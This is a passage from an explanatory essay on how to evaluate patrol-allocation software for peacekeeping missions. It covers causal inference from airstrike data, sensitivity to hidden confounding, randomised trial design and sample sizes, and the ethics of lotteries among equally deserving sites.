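Long strategies are hard to evaluate because the daily weights are multiplied together. If every day's map were twice as likely under the new strategy, the weight would be 2 for a one-day strategy, 128 for a week and more than a billion for 30 days. A few unusual weeks could then determine the answer. Papadogeorgou and colleagues therefore divided by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimates more stable, and tested strategies whose strike locations resembled those of 2006.

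Confounding was severe, because most strikes supported American troops who were already under attack. To adjust for this, the researchers modelled the military's decisions using attacks and strikes over the previous day, week and month, along with aid spending, population and distance from roads and cities. After adjustment, sustaining more strikes for a week or a month appeared to increase insurgent attacks. Concentrating strikes on Baghdad for a month appeared to reduce attacks there but increase them around Mosul, so an evaluator who looked only at Baghdad would have recommended the strategy. The researchers found some evidence of displacement up to 400 km away.

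Mukaigawara and colleagues extended the method and found that small-arms attacks rose by about 7.5 to 26 a day when strikes increased for one to two weeks. The increases were statistically significant only after about nine days, so a three-day evaluation would probably have missed them. About 70 per cent of the effect was within 10 km of major roads. Strikes that hit civilian buildings led to no clear extra increase, which the researchers interpret as a sign that insurgents attacked to show resolve rather than to avenge civilians. A 2026 analysis of Vietnam and Afghanistan using the method again suggested that bombing moved insurgent violence without suppressing it.

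In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Spatio-Temporal Causal Inference*, Zhou, Imai and colleagues (2024) adapted the approach to estimate how effects differ between places, which is what an optimiser needs. They found that places with more prior aid tended to have more insurgent attacks after airstrikes, contrary to counterinsurgency theory.

Patrols differ from airstrikes, so these estimates don't apply to peacekeeping, but the method might. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) points out that the method needs many time periods and a correct model of how decisions were made. Two years of patrols whose routes change daily would provide 730 different maps, whereas a base that stays in one place for that time would provide almost no variation to learn from.

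### How much hidden confounding would change the answer

A sensitivity analysis calculates how much unrecorded information would have to matter to change the conclusion. In the example with 30 districts, the new rule seemed to prevent 24 attacks, assuming that each district like South would still have three attacks with a unit present. If the eight such districts that had no unit were more dangerous than the records showed, and would have six attacks each even with a unit, the gain would be zero. Commanders can then discuss whether a difference of three attacks per district is plausible.

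Papadogeorgou and colleagues tested how sensitive their findings were to hidden confounding. They supposed that their model's estimate of the likelihood of each day's strikes was wrong by a factor of at most Γ (gamma), where Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Their findings held only up to Γ = 1.12, so they might not hold if unrecorded information made those estimates wrong by more than about 12 per cent. The researchers attribute some of this fragility to sparse data and say their findings need further analysis. One informant's phone call could easily change the chance of a particular patrol by more than 12 per cent, so a mission should expect its own findings to be similarly fragile.

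It is hard to know whether a given Γ is large. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, suggest measuring hidden confounding against the confounding that analysts can see:

U ≤ ΓM,

where U is the distortion from unmeasured factors and M is the distortion that would result from leaving out measured ones. Here Γ is a ratio between the two. If leaving out road access changes the estimate by one attack per district, and it would take a change of three to erase the gain, hidden factors would have to matter three times as much as roads.

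The comparison is reliable only if M is well chosen. If the analyst leaves out the number of roads but keeps travel time, the estimate may hardly change, because the two variables contain similar information. McClean and colleagues therefore recommend considering groups of related variables and allowing for uncertainty in M. Even then, information from a commander's secret source may matter more than everything in the database.

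Researchers are also trying to correct for hidden factors using indirect signs of them. For example, bus fares might rise when drivers hear of danger that no report mentions. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) develops such a method for effects that spread between places. So far its tests have used artificial data, and one of its main conditions becomes less reliable as the area of possible spillover grows.

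An optimiser can unintentionally produce better evidence when it acts on score thresholds. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) studied an algorithm that the US military used to target airstrikes in Vietnam. The algorithm rounded its scores, so places with almost the same score could receive different amounts of bombing. The paper compared places on either side of the rounding thresholds and found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity. A mission whose software sends units to every district that scores above 70 could similarly compare districts scoring 69 and 71. It would have to save the original scores and stop staff from adjusting them, and the result would apply only to districts near the threshold.

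### A trial among equally deserving sites

A trial avoids the problem of secret tips by assigning patrols at random. Commanders first set aside the sites that must have a patrol and those that do not need one. They then pair remaining sites that they judge equally deserving, with only one patrol available for each pair. The software ranks one site in each pair higher, and a coin toss decides whether the patrol goes to that site or the other.

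Comparing sites with and without patrols shows whether patrols reduce attacks. Comparing pairs where the coin toss matched the software's ranking with pairs where it went against the ranking shows whether following the ranking leads to fewer attacks. The trial cannot show what happens at sites where commanders strongly disagree with the software, because those sites would never be in a pair.

Sites should be far enough apart that a patrol at one has little effect on the others. Faridani and Leung (2026), in *Designing Spatial Treatments*, study how to choose this spacing when effects fade gradually with distance. Their design draws candidate sites at random, drops some until the rest are at least a distance r apart, and then randomises which remaining sites get the intervention. A larger r reduces the distortion from neighbouring patrols but leaves fewer sites. Doubling r cuts the number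 of sites that fit to about a quarter. Listing more candidate sites does not help once the region is full, because the design discards the extra ones.

The buffer land between the sites would still need its normal patrols, or people there would be left unprotected. Those patrols should stay the same regardless of the random assignment.

People other than the patrols should measure the outcome, for example through household surveys or village reporters who work the same way at every site. The evaluator should decide in advance how close an attack must be to a site to count. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) shows that such choices can have a sizeable effect on a spatial experiment's results.

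An aid experiment in wartime Afghanistan shows that violence can be measured in more than one way. According to the American Economic Association, Beath and colleagues (2025) studied grants of up to $60,000 for village projects in ten districts. They used declassified US military reports to count incidents within 15 km of each village, and surveyed nearly 14,000 villagers in three rounds. A mission using the same 15 km radius would need to keep its sites at least 30 km apart so that no attack counted for two sites.

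### How many sites a trial needs

Suppose that 20 per cent of sites suffer an attack in a month without a patrol and 14 per cent do with one. The usual standards are a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if patrols have no effect and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. If every month at every site were independent, each arm of the trial would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) / (0.20 − 0.14)² ≈ 611 site-months.

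But months at the same site resemble one another, so a second month adds less information than a new site would. With m months per site and a correlation of c between them, the required number of site-months is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. For 12 months and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 3.2. Each arm then needs about 1,955 site-months, or 163 sites, and the whole trial needs 326 sites.

That is far more than most missions could provide. Zeng's main analysis, which spanned 27 years, had only 436 African cells with peacekeepers. If each patrolled site needed a platoon of 30 soldiers, 163 sites would need about 4,900 soldiers, nearly a third of everyone serving in the UN mission in the Central African Republic at the end of 2025. Even in the tightest possible arrangement, 326 sites at least 50 km apart would fill a country about the size of the Central African Republic.

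A mission could change the design in several ways:

| Design | Sites needed in total |
|---|---|
| 12 months, attacks fall from 20% to 14% | 326 |
| 24 months, same fall | About 286 |
| 12 months, attacks fall from 20% to 10% | About 106 |
| Each site has a patrol for 6 of 12 months, fall from 20% to 14% | About 82 |

Running the trial for longer barely helps, but switching patrols on and off at each site helps much more because each site can then be compared with itself. However, the calculation is only valid if a patrol's effect stops when it leaves, and the delayed retaliation in Iraq is a reason to think it may not. Leaving a gap between periods would reduce this problem but make the trial longer. Several missions could also run the same trial and combine their results, if patrols do similar work in each.

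A trial that is too small can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With 40 sites per arm for 12 months, the chance of detecting the fall from 20 to 14 per cent is only about 28 per cent. An estimated fall would have to be at least 8.5 points to be statistically significant, so any significant fall would exaggerate the true fall of six points.

Testing the software's ranking of sites takes even more data. If patrolling the site the software prefers prevents attacks in three more months per hundred than patrolling the other site, each arm needs about 4,900 pair-months, even with no correlation between months. That is eight times the number of site-months needed to show that patrols work. A realistic trial could therefore show that patrols help without showing whether the optimiser sends them to the right places.

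### Consent, withheld protection and adversaries

The most serious objection to a trial is that it withholds protection from some people so that others can learn. A mission can reply that it already leaves many villages without patrols, and that a lottery among equally deserving villages is at least as fair as choosing the one with the better road. This reply holds if the trial does not reduce the total number of patrols and commanders have no reason to prefer one site. If a new threat appears, commanders must be free to send a patrol at once. The evaluator should record the change but keep the site in its original group for the main analysis, since removing it would undo the randomisation.

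A commander who needs 163 pairs of sites but has only 60 will be tempted to call sites equally deserving when they are not. An ethics board outside the mission should therefore approve the eligibility criteria before anyone knows how many sites will qualify. If too few do, the trial should not go ahead, because it would impose whatever risks it carries with little chance of learning anything.

Consent is difficult because a patrol affects everyone in a village and nobody can opt out alone. The mission can ask community leaders, but a leader threatened by an armed group cannot agree or refuse freely. The host government may also want a say, although its own soldiers may be among the attackers. Missions already move patrols every week without asking villagers, so it is reasonable to argue that the patrols in a trial need no special permission. But interviews about violence can endanger the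 people who answer, so each person should be able to decline without losing any protection.

Armed groups might also exploit a trial if they learned which villages would have no patrol for a year. The mission can tell communities that it assigns some patrols at random, but keep the assignments secret and redraw them every few weeks. Attackers may still notice a pattern, and frequent draws make long-term effects harder to measure.

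Armed groups can exploit a fixed rule that has no lottery. For example, if software sends a unit to every village that had more than three attacks last month, a group can stop at three in each village and move on. Some randomness makes patrols harder to predict, so security concerns partly favour a lottery. But a trial's results may no longer hold once armed groups have studied the software for a year or two.

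Political resistance may be the largest obstacle. Governments that send troops may refuse to have their soldiers assigned at random to a dangerous road, and mission leaders may fear a published finding that patrols achieved nothing. Both could agree in advance to publish the results after a delay, without naming villages or contingents. A mission that refuses a trial and uses an untested optimiser still leaves some people without protection, and if the optimiser's rule is bad, the mission may never find out.

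### Monitoring after the trial

If the mission adopts the software, it should keep assigning a small share of patrols by lottery among equally deserving sites. The lottery preserves overlap, so evaluators can assess future rules, and it gives them exact probabilities to use in the formula. The mission should also record every recommendation, whether a commander overrode it, and why.

A small lottery detects problems slowly. If four of a mission's 40 units go to randomly chosen sites each month, they provide 48 site-months a year. Even if the patrols doubled the monthly chance of an attack from 20 to 40 per cent, the test would need about 79 site-months in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, which would take around 20 months. So the mission also needs investigators who visit villages soon after an attack and ask whether the attackers had been watching the patrols.
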